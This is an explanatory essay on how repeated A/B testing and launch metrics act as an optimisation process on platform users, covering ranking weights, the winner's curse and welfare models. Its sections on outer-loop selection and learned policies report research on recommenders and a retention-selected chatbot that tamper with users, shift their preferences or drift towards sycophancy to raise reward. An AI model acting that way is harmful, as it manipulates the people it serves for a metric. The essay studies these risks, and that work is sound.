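# A/B testing and launch metrics as an optimisation process acting on users

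## How do platforms decide which ranking changes to launch?

Social networks, video sites, shops and travel sites hold far more items than any user could look at, so each runs a ranking system, which is software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Companies change these systems all the time. They usually decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives different users different versions of the product and compares what they do. If the new version does better on the company's chosen metrics, the company releases it to everyone, or "launches" it, and engineers start work on the next change.

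Most of those metrics record behaviour. Engagement metrics cover the actions users take on items, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Retention metrics cover whether and how often users come back, such as the number of daily active users (DAU). Server logs don't directly record user value, meaning how well the product serves what people want on reflection and over time. A company that tests and launches thousands of changes a year ends up with a product fitted to its users' measured reactions, even if nobody planned this and no part of the software was trained to optimise for it.

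### How a feed puts items in order

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts how the user would engage with each one. It filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, then mixes the ranked posts with advertisements, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that each request gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 35 reach the feed.

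The predictions are probabilities, one for each kind of action. To get a single score per post, the software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + …

Unwelcome actions, such as clicking "not interested" or reporting the post, carry negative weights. This design is also common on platforms other than X. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the typical core of a ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* is their write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large content-ranking platforms.

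*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists the ranking weights X published in August 2026. A like gets 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing the post by copying its link 20, while "not interested" gets −43.2 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that a given viewer will take that action, regardless of how many people have already done so, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a huge weight.

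Plaza, an invented social network, uses X's weights for likes, reposts and "not interested" but gives replies a weight of only 2. It has to rank two posts for one user: a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative remark about politics.

| Action | Weight | Probability, photo | Probability, remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
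| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The photo scores 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.020 − 0.0432 = 0.0868. The remark scores 0.030 + 0.030 + 0.080 − 0.0864 = 0.0536, so the photo goes first. If the reply weight rises from 2 to 5, the photo scores 0.1168 and the remark 0.1736. Changing that one number in a configuration file reverses the order, even though the user's tastes and the model's predictions of them stay the same.

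The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights often. X's reply weight, for example, was 13.5 in the code it released in 2023 and 5.0 in the August 2026 version, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X also adjusts scores in other ways. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and it lowers the score of each further post by the same author so that one account cannot fill the feed. The public code is incomplete because X held back some of its systems. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that these systems use X's Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

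### One change, from proposal to launch

Suppose an engineer at Plaza thinks the feed has too little conversation in it and proposes exactly this change, a reply weight of 5 in place of 2. (X has a real change of the same sort. By JOPR's reading, it adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other.)

Engineers usually test a new ranking offline first, using stored data to check whether it would have placed the items users went on to choose nearer the top. This check is easy to run, but it can mislead. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new search-ranking model at the travel company Airbnb. Updating each guest's browsing history in real time improved the model's offline ranking measures by more than 5%, but the gain did not carry over to live users. The model kept showing guests listings they had already looked at, which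 matched their eventual bookings in the stored data but did not help them decide.

So Plaza runs an A/B test. It passes each user's ID through a hash function, a fixed scrambling rule whose output is as good as random, and uses the result to place one million users in a treatment group and another million in a control group. The treatment group gets the new weight. The control group keeps the old one. A given user lands in the same group on every visit; Airbnb assigns its guests in the same way. Since only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average in everything else, down to how bored people are that week, and a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the change. (On a social network the separation leaks a little, because a reply written by a treated user can turn up in a control user's notifications.)

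After two weeks, control users have opened Plaza on 8.000 days on average and treated users on 8.020. The estimated effect is 0.020 days per user, a rise of 0.25%. How much of that could be luck? Users differ a lot, say with a standard deviation of 4.5 days, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups of n users each is

difference ± 1.96 × 4.5 × √(2/n).

With a million users per group this gives 0.020 ± 0.012, or roughly 0.008 to 0.032 days. The interval excludes zero, so Plaza's analysts call the result statistically significant. With 100,000 users per group the interval would have run from about −0.019 to 0.059, too wide to show whether the change helped or hurt.

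Effects of this size are normal for a mature product. Zha and colleagues call a 0.3% improvement very significant for Airbnb search, and their new model raised the number of guests making a booking by 0.55%. Another Airbnb paper, *Proximity Features* (2026), reports that a change to the company's marketing pages raised global bookings by 0.011%.

With effects this small, a useless change can easily look good by chance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats launching a feature that does not improve the primary metric as the basic error. It lists ways analysts make this error more likely, such as checking the results every day and stopping on the first good one, or picking the metric after seeing which one moved. The *Proximity Features* paper states that its experiments ran long enough "to reach statistical significance", which leaves it unclear whether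 the team fixed the length in advance or waited for a significant result.

Plaza's analysts put the numbers on a dashboard. At the top is the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the single metric used to decide whether a treatment succeeded. Plaza's OEC is days active. Below it are the guardrail metrics, which the change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set limit. Plaza allows "not interested" clicks to rise by at most 1%, and they rose by 0.6%. As an example of a real limit, *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), on advertising auctions, requires a new policy to keep at least 97% of a value score built from clicks and purchases, which permits a loss of up to 3%.

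At the review meeting, the engineer shows the gain in days active and a 3% rise in replies. Someone from the safety team points out that political quarrels now take up more of the feed, which no metric on the dashboard counts, and someone else asks what the change will cost to maintain. Reviewers on real platforms can also consider such arguments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry experts agree that experimental estimates are one of several inputs to a launch decision, which often also depends on judgments about costs and benefits that the aggregate metrics miss.

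Airbnb has published its rule for launching new search ranking models. Tests usually run for three weeks. To qualify for launch, a model has to raise the company's main business metrics with a p-value under 0.05 (meaning that a change with no effect would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty), and every guardrail has to hold. Even a model that qualifies typically needs extensive review across the organisation, and launches are rare, according to Zha and colleagues. The rule's effect on users depends heavily on the metric it uses. Airbnb's key metrics are uncancelled bookings and the nights they cover, and guests have usually thought before spending hundreds of dollars. A social network could apply the same rule to time spent and get a very different product.

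Plaza approves the change and releases the new reply weight, 5, to 99% of users. The remaining 1% keep the old weight as a holdout group, which is a set of users kept off one or more launched changes so that the company can measure the changes' lasting or combined effect. For everyone else, 5 becomes the baseline that the next proposal must outperform.

### How many tests, and how long they last

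Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They cite public figures of more than 25,000 tests a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft (some 270 a day), and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta. These totals include every sort of test, such as those of button designs and notification settings, so only some involve ranking changes, and most of the tested changes may never launch.

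Sigerson and colleagues say tests typically last between three days and three months, though the length varies a lot by type of business. A social network may have its answer in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. A 2019 survey of 13 organisations, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

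Executives, meanwhile, usually follow business results by the quarter or the year. The workshop participants agreed unanimously that platforms care most about long-term outcomes and that ordinary experiments can't feasibly run long enough to observe them. The standard practice is to predict the long-term effect from a surrogate, which is a short-term metric or a combination of several. The model problem in *Evaluating for the Long Term* is to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users over six months.

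### Four meanings of "maximise"

A platform company has objectives at several levels, so critics, who often say it maximises engagement, and people inside the company, who often deny it, can both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, and Plaza's objectives at each level show how much they can differ.

| Level | Use | Typical metrics | At Plaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | DAU, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking content | Daily active users |
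| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6–12 months, measured against a holdout group | Change in impressions, DAU or quality | Extra days active from a year of launches |
| Launch objective | Deciding on one change after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality | Days active over two weeks, with guardrails |
| Value function objective | Ranking items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Weighted sum of likes, reposts, replies and "not interested" |

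The critics' claim is close to literally true at the bottom level, which holds the ranking weights, because Plaza's software sorts posts by a sum of predicted engagement minus a penalty for expected annoyance. At the launch level, the claim would mean that Plaza releases whatever raises clicks and replies within two weeks. This is false under Plaza's own rule, which is based on days active, but it would be true of a team with a reply target. At the holdback level, the claim would mean that a team's launches, taken together, have raised engagement compared with users who received none of them.

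Tom Cunningham argues in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. Most listed platforms report their number of active users every quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. Teams still get short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. His account rests largely on experience in the industry, and he notes that outsiders would struggle to check it because many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so they can't tell from a record of launches which of the two was decisive. He also acknowledges that engagement matters in its own right, since one user's reply gives another user a reason to come back.

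In this picture, the lower-level metrics are mostly proxy metrics, which a company uses because what it cares about is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. For example, predicted replies stand in for a good session, and two weeks of activity stands in for a year of it. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. A participant in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* gave the example of a company that finds, in its past experiments, that changes raising engagement at day 7 also raised it at day 60. A team then targets the day-7 figure and raises it by sending every user a notification every seven days, but the past experiments no longer give any reason to expect more engagement at day 60.

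## Why can repeated A/B testing count as optimisation, and how does it compare with a learned policy?

The imagined team that raised its day-7 figure with a notification every seven days needed no machine learning. An optimisation process, in the broad sense, is any procedure that reliably pushes a system towards higher values of some quantity, and a launch cycle can do this. Engineers produce variants of the product. The company tests each variant on a chosen metric and launches one that scores well. That variant becomes the baseline for the next round, so its gain carries over as the company repeats the process many times. If the company picked variants at random, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and if it returned to the old baseline after every test, nothing would accumulate.

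People who run A/B testing programmes describe them as optimisation. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) write that the vast majority of experiments in private companies aim to optimise a metric. Working with data from Netflix, they treat a whole programme of tests as a single problem. The company has a fixed pool of users and a list of untested ideas, and must decide how many users to give each test and which ideas to launch so that the total expected gain is as large as possible.

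Repeated A/B testing can optimise a metric even when the software itself isn't trained on it. Suppose Plaza uses a ranker that is trained only to predict the next click and puts the likeliest post on top. Engineers build twenty versions, which differ in details such as how quickly old clicks lose weight. All twenty predict clicks about equally well, but one slightly overestimates clicks on the first instalments of serial stories. Users who read a first instalment tend to come back the next day for the second, so this version wins on days active and Plaza launches it. The next twenty versions are small modifications of the winner, and the ones that rank serials highest again do best. After enough rounds the feed is full of cliffhangers, because the launch decisions selected for return visits even though every ranker was trained only on next clicks.

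### What fifty rounds add up to

To estimate how fast such a process can move, suppose that in each round Plaza tests twenty variants, launches the one with the best measured effect on days active, and starts the next round from it. Sudijono and colleagues report that true effects typically centre around zero with a wide spread, so let the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2%. Let the measurement error also have a standard deviation of 0.2%, independent for each variant. With Plaza's users, that precision requires about 160,000 people in each group.

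A measured effect is the true effect plus the error, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283%. The largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to raise days active by about 1.87 × 0.283 = 0.53%.

It won't really do so. The variant that comes out on top probably had a good true effect and also good luck. Writing τ for the standard deviation of the true effects and s for that of the error, the best estimate of what a variant is worth is

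expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is the zero-mean case of a formula that Sudijono and colleagues use. At Plaza, τ and s are equal, so half of the apparent gain is real and the winner raises days active by about 0.26%. Fifty such rounds, at two weeks each, take roughly two years and raise days active by about 14% (1.0026^50). Compounding the measured gains would instead give 30%.

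Statisticians call this gap the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it arises at Meta, where teams use the same experiment to decide whether to launch a change and to estimate its effect. Each estimate is unbiased before selection, but the launched changes are selected for their high estimates. The bias grows with the measurement error and the launch threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. The paper's correction discounts a very large measured effect much less than Plaza's formula would, because luck rarely produces one. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, warns that summing uncorrected estimates can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved and so send resources to the wrong teams.

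The curse spoils the estimate more than the choice. If all twenty tests are equally precise, the variant with the highest measured effect is still the best bet. Noise does slow the process down, though, and so does a poor supply of ideas:

| Assumptions | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 0.37% | 0.37% | +20% |
| Error of 0.2% (the example above) | 0.53% | 0.26% | +14% |
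| Error of 0.4% | 0.84% | 0.17% | +9% |
| Error of 0.2%, average idea worth −0.1% | 0.43% | 0.16% | +9% |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic for an established platform. Sudijono and colleagues assume an average effect of zero or less for mature programmes, because teams have already made the easy improvements. All four rows assume that the gains last and combine without interfering with each other. Mudd and colleagues describe a similar assumption, that effects add up, as a common and reasonable approximation when effects are small and experiments run independently. The assumption is riskier over fifty rounds on the same feed.

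Most of the 14% comes from repetition. Fifty rounds of twenty variants make a thousand tests. If Plaza tested all thousand variants at once and launched only the best, it would gain about 0.46%, because the best of a thousand isn't much better than the best of twenty.

There is a standard way to measure how strong this sort of selection is. Give every possible variant a score u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of other variants it would beat. A variant picked at random has a uniformly distributed u, whereas the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The distance between the two distributions, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

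log n − (n − 1)/n,

with a natural logarithm and a unit called the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the best of twenty this gives 2.05 nats. For the best of a thousand it gives 5.9, and for fifty independent rounds of twenty it gives 102. The formula counts all selection on the measured result, including the part that merely rewards lucky errors, and it has nothing to say about whether the selected product is good for anyone.

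Slingshot AI has published a small example of this process on Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report eight rounds of selection on Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how it talks to users. They did not change the underlying language model. AI agents drafted new prompts from the previous round's conversations. In each round, the researchers tested one to three new prompts against the current one for about 48 hours and kept the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day.

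Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner, but only two of the winners passed the usual 95% threshold. The measured gains compound to a relative rise of 29.4%, or 13.2% after correcting for the winner's curse. The 95% band around the corrected total stays above zero from the fifth round onwards. Together, these mostly inconclusive tests gave fairly solid evidence of a gain. App-wide next-day retention rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

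A company that only wants to raise its metric can be right to keep the best performer whether or not the result is statistically significant. Sudijono and colleagues show that if the average idea has no effect and launches cost nothing, the company gains most by launching every change with a positive estimate. Under the same no-cost assumption, they recommend that Netflix run many more tests, with smaller groups and looser thresholds. A company that followed this advice would optimise faster but know less about each change it launched.

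### An outer loop around a short-sighted learner

Plaza's cliffhangers are a made-up example. The best-known experiment on the same mechanism, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), used toy worlds. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score in two ways. It can predict better, or it can make its audience easier to predict by driving some users away or changing what the others like. In the paper, "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes, and an incentive is "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. Training that rewards only the immediate result usually hides the incentive to change the audience, because the reward for changing it comes later.

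Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training as a second loop around the training. This method trains many learners side by side and, every few steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the settings. It resembles the launch cycle, but it is faster and automatic.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

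| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting gives it half a point more now but lowers its next reward by a full point, so steady defection yields −1/2 per round, compared with 0 for steady cooperation. The researchers trained the learner to count only the current reward, and they wanted it to defect. Cooperation would mean it had started giving up current reward for later reward.

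On its own, the learner defected almost every time. Adding population-based training, without changing the rewards, made it cooperate often. The effect was stronger with shorter intervals between selections and with more learners, since a larger population is more likely to contain a few unusual ones. In a second test, the learner had to guess two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess at one made the other easier to guess next time. Selection had a similar effect here and led the learner to make the bad guesses.

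The outer loop's longer evaluation period only partly explains the cooperation, which appeared even when that period was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be collecting the reward for that earlier move when it is scored. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. Q-learning, a common algorithm, needed no outer loop. From a particular starting point, it settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards.

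Their last experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article increased that reader's interest in similar ones, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, typically until a single type remained. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%; below that, there was less drift with selection than without it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation. The experiment shows that selection can amplify such an effect where it exists, but doesn't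 show how far real readers' interests move.

This carries over closely to a launch cycle in one respect. Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment so that a learner can't benefit from the changes it has made. It brought both simple tests back to nearly normal but did not work on the news site. The equivalent on a platform would be to move every user to a different variant each day. Plaza instead keeps users in the same group for the whole test, because otherwise it could not measure retention. A variant's measured retention therefore includes the effect of any change it makes to its users' habits. A company that selects on retention is deliberately rewarding the delayed effects that short-sighted training ignores.

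In other respects the launch cycle is a much weaker loop. The effect in the simple tests needed large populations (a thousand learners in some runs) and very frequent selection, whereas Plaza has twenty variants and selects once a fortnight. Population-based training also copies everything the winner has learned, many times within one training run. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives it more control than methods that only adjust settings, which is all that many launches do.

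Later work has extended the argument more than it has tested it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) apply it directly to platforms. They write that even without reinforcement learning, the outer loop of training, retraining and tuning systems on short-term metrics might create pressure towards long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits. They cite the 2020 experiments in support of this possibility.

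*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a more recent simulation, isolates the role of selection, although it is documents that adapt. For twenty rounds, one language model ranked documents and another rewrote some of the losers to resemble the winners, with no planning ahead. The link between having winning features and being a good document weakened in all six subject areas. The researchers repeated the test in three of those areas with the rewriting aimed at random features, and the link weakened much less or not at all, so repeated change alone does not explain the result.

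The Ash deployment shows that selection on next-day behaviour can change what real users do without any retraining, but it can't show how. A user may come back to a chatbot because it helped or because talking to it has become a habit, and next-day retention counts both.

### Against a learned policy

Researchers have worried for years about recommenders that learn a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that practically all the leading designs could learn to tamper with users, which means raising the reward by changing the people who supply it, and urges significant caution before anyone uses them for media. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that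 systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose using a model of users built from past behaviour to estimate these shifts before deployment, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe.

A similar worry applies to chatbots, which developers often train by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that this rewards whatever wins approval, possibly including an authoritative tone in a wrong answer. Slingshot's process applied a related pressure to Ash through the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried to limit this pressure by excluding any prompt that did worse on their tests for safety and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

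Two results from industry bear on whether a launch cycle optimises a product against its users' behaviour as surely as a learned policy would, and they seem to disagree. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a change at YouTube. The old system combined predictions of user behaviour using a hand-designed formula. Its settings came from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next ones. The new system learned the formula by reinforcement learning, with long-term user satisfaction as the reward. In a live test of about a week, it beat the old system by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). A better model of how people scan a list of videos then added 0.66%. The 0.21% gain is about as large as the gain from one winning round at Plaza.

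Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), engineers at Meta, disagree. In *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, they write that reinforcement learning has not yet been shown to outperform Bayesian optimisation for tuning online systems, since it often needs thousands to millions of trials. They aren't neutral, because they build and use Bayesian optimisation themselves. But the two accounts can both be right, since Feng and colleagues are describing how to choose a few settings for an entire system, while Wu and colleagues are describing how to learn a rule that scores each video for each viewer.

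The YouTube case also shows that a company can combine the two approaches. Its engineers used A/B tests to decide whether to launch the learned ranker, and live experiments to set the weights of the secondary objectives in its reward, so the launch cycle selected both the policy and part of its objective.

A learned policy's clearest advantage is that it can search over many more settings. *Combining online and offline tests to improve News Feed ranking* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes how Facebook tuned up to 20 ranking settings at once, using a simulator and as few as 40 A/B tests. YouTube's learned formula has on the order of 10,000 adjustable numbers. A choice between launching one of twenty variants and launching nothing can pass at most 4.4 bits of information from users' behaviour to the product. Fifty rounds can pass about 220 bits, equivalent to fewer than 30 characters of plain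 text. However, YouTube's ranker can only reorder the videos it receives, while a launch cycle can change notifications, buttons, sign-up pages and the design of the ranker itself.

Many recommenders trained with reinforcement learning don't plan far ahead, which weakens another apparent advantage of learned policies over A/B testing. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) maximises reward within a single visit. It beat conventionally trained models on logged data but wasn't tested live. *RecoMind* (2025) also aims at satisfaction within a session, and describes moving an existing system to reinforcement learning as costly and risky. Plaza's two-week test covers a longer period than a single session.

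Companies can extend the period further. In one test at Meta, the best of three variants on the first day was no longer the best a week later. Feng and colleagues therefore run a long experiment alongside a series of short ones and use the long one to predict which short-run winners will last. The longer period matters for users because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe, no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, and a longer horizon leaves more room for manipulation. The launch cycle still does not plan for individual users. A learned policy can pick up in training the strategy of showing a viewer a duller video now so that the same viewer watches more later, whereas a launch cycle gets that behaviour only if one of the variants already has it.

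The same limit applies to personalisation. Plaza's feeds differ from user to user because the predictions differ, but each launch decision depends on an average over everyone in the test. A change that brings most people back slightly more often but drives a few away can raise that average and be launched. A learned policy can treat the two groups differently if it has information that distinguishes them. YouTube's policy, for example, receives demographic details among other inputs.

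A learned policy also adapts faster than repeated A/B testing. YouTube trains its ranker continuously on the past few days of viewing, using around 1% of traffic. Feng and colleagues say that tests lasting weeks leave room for only two to four rounds of tuning in practice, although each round can compare 8 to 64 variants. Their combined design completes a typical four rounds in the time of one long test. A large platform makes up some of the difference by running thousands of experiments at once.

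All this supports the objection that the launch cycle isn't an optimiser in any worrying sense, because people think up the variants, which makes the search slow and weak, and people can stop it. The numbers support the first point, but they don't account for how well people choose what to try. Evolution and population-based training make changes blindly, whereas Plaza's engineers propose changes they expect to raise the metric. In an afternoon, a person can come up with the idea of sending a notification every seven days. A learned policy might need a very large number of trials to find it, and a ranking policy could never find it, because sending notifications isn't among its possible actions. "As surely" fairly describes the direction in which a launch cycle moves a product, as long as the tests are accurate enough and the ideas keep coming, but it overstates how finely the process can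 fit the product to each person.

Human review, where it happens, is a real difference between repeated A/B testing and a learned policy. A reviewer can understand a reply weight that goes from 2 to 5, or read a new prompt for a chatbot, and clinicians reviewed the candidates for Ash before any user saw them. With a policy that keeps retraining, reviewers mostly approve the training procedure and then rely on automatic checks. But many variants in ordinary A/B tests are also newly trained neural networks, such as Airbnb's search model, and reviewers can judge those only by their results. Some tuning has no reviewer. At Meta, a person often helps choose the next batch of variants when each test takes a few days, but when tests last less than a day, the software runs the whole sequence by itself. Feng and colleagues credit their system with more than 30 major launches a year on average.

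Stopping the process is also easier than undoing it, for either kind of system. Plaza can set the reply weight back to 2 in a minute, and YouTube could go back to an older ranker. By then, though, Plaza's engineers may have picked dozens of later changes because they worked well with a weight of 5, so going back to 2 won't restore the old product. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that choosing any recommender means choosing its effects on people's states of mind. Resetting the weight doesn't reverse those effects in someone who has spent two years getting used to a more quarrelsome feed, or bring back someone who left because of it.

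## When does selecting for engagement work against users?

A launch cycle that keeps raising engagement may still be good for users, and platforms have a decent argument that it often is. People mostly click on, read and watch things they like, so a feed that predicts those actions well saves them from searching through everything else, and they come back.

Experiments support the claim that users return more often to feeds ranked by predicted engagement. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spend much less time on the product and return less often. In one Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a larger trial in 2020, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the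 company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures measure consumption, so the evidence on retention comes mainly from platform staff describing their own unpublished tests. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the normal feeds used many other signals too.

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley who helped to run that workshop, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people do spend more of their time on things that matter to them. Some direct evidence on welfare is consistent with this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues,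 who found that personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though some gained far more than others.

Cunningham and colleagues' participants generally found that actions that take time, effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, predict long-run retention better than quick ones. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), users came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones, whereas heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of retention. The session-length comparison is observational, so it may only show that keen users do more of everything.

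All of this leaves open whether people who use a product more are better off for it.

### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants its users to be happy and ignores profit, but can only see what they consume. It compares the platform to a kind party host who judges only by what guests eat, and so refills any bowl they empty. Refilling the salad does no harm, but a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

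In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as the user's welfare. The user scrolls through items one at a time. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and otherwise it has had enough for this visit. Items are worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

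A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user is then ready to leave, but can't until an impulse fails to fire, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the phases gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Raising p increases the first sum and decreases the second. Suppose a Plaza user has v = 3 and W = 1, and starts with a feed that has no moreishness.

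| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen visits from five items to eight. An A/B test on session length would score them equally, although one raises welfare by 60% and the other cuts it by 30%. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, doesn't open it. A company that kept increasing moreishness would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

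Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping items can also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, welfare increases at first and peaks at 11.5, when visits last about six items. It then falls to zero at nearly twenty items, where engagement peaks. Launches along this path would help users at first and later hurt them, while session length would keep rising.

The model also makes the retention defence more precise. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit, the number of people who visit is better evidence of welfare than the length of their sessions. If sessions grow while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. Plaza's metric, days active, is therefore a better choice than time spent, but it can miss large falls in welfare. In the table, welfare falls from 10 to 1 and the user keeps visiting, because a visit is still slightly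 better than the alternative. Across many users with different alternatives, some would stop visiting earlier, so days active would decline more gradually.

People also don't choose every visit. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a post embedded on another site, which someone can see without choosing to open the platform. A notification probably works similarly. The users in their model don't form habits either, so it leaves out one of the main reasons someone might keep returning to a product they no longer value.

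A critic could object that nobody has the right to declare the reflective self the real one. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which builds a similar model, answers that any recommender has to serve one self or the other, and that users offered the choice in advance would pick the system that helps them resist temptation. A platform could test this prediction about users by offering them the choice.

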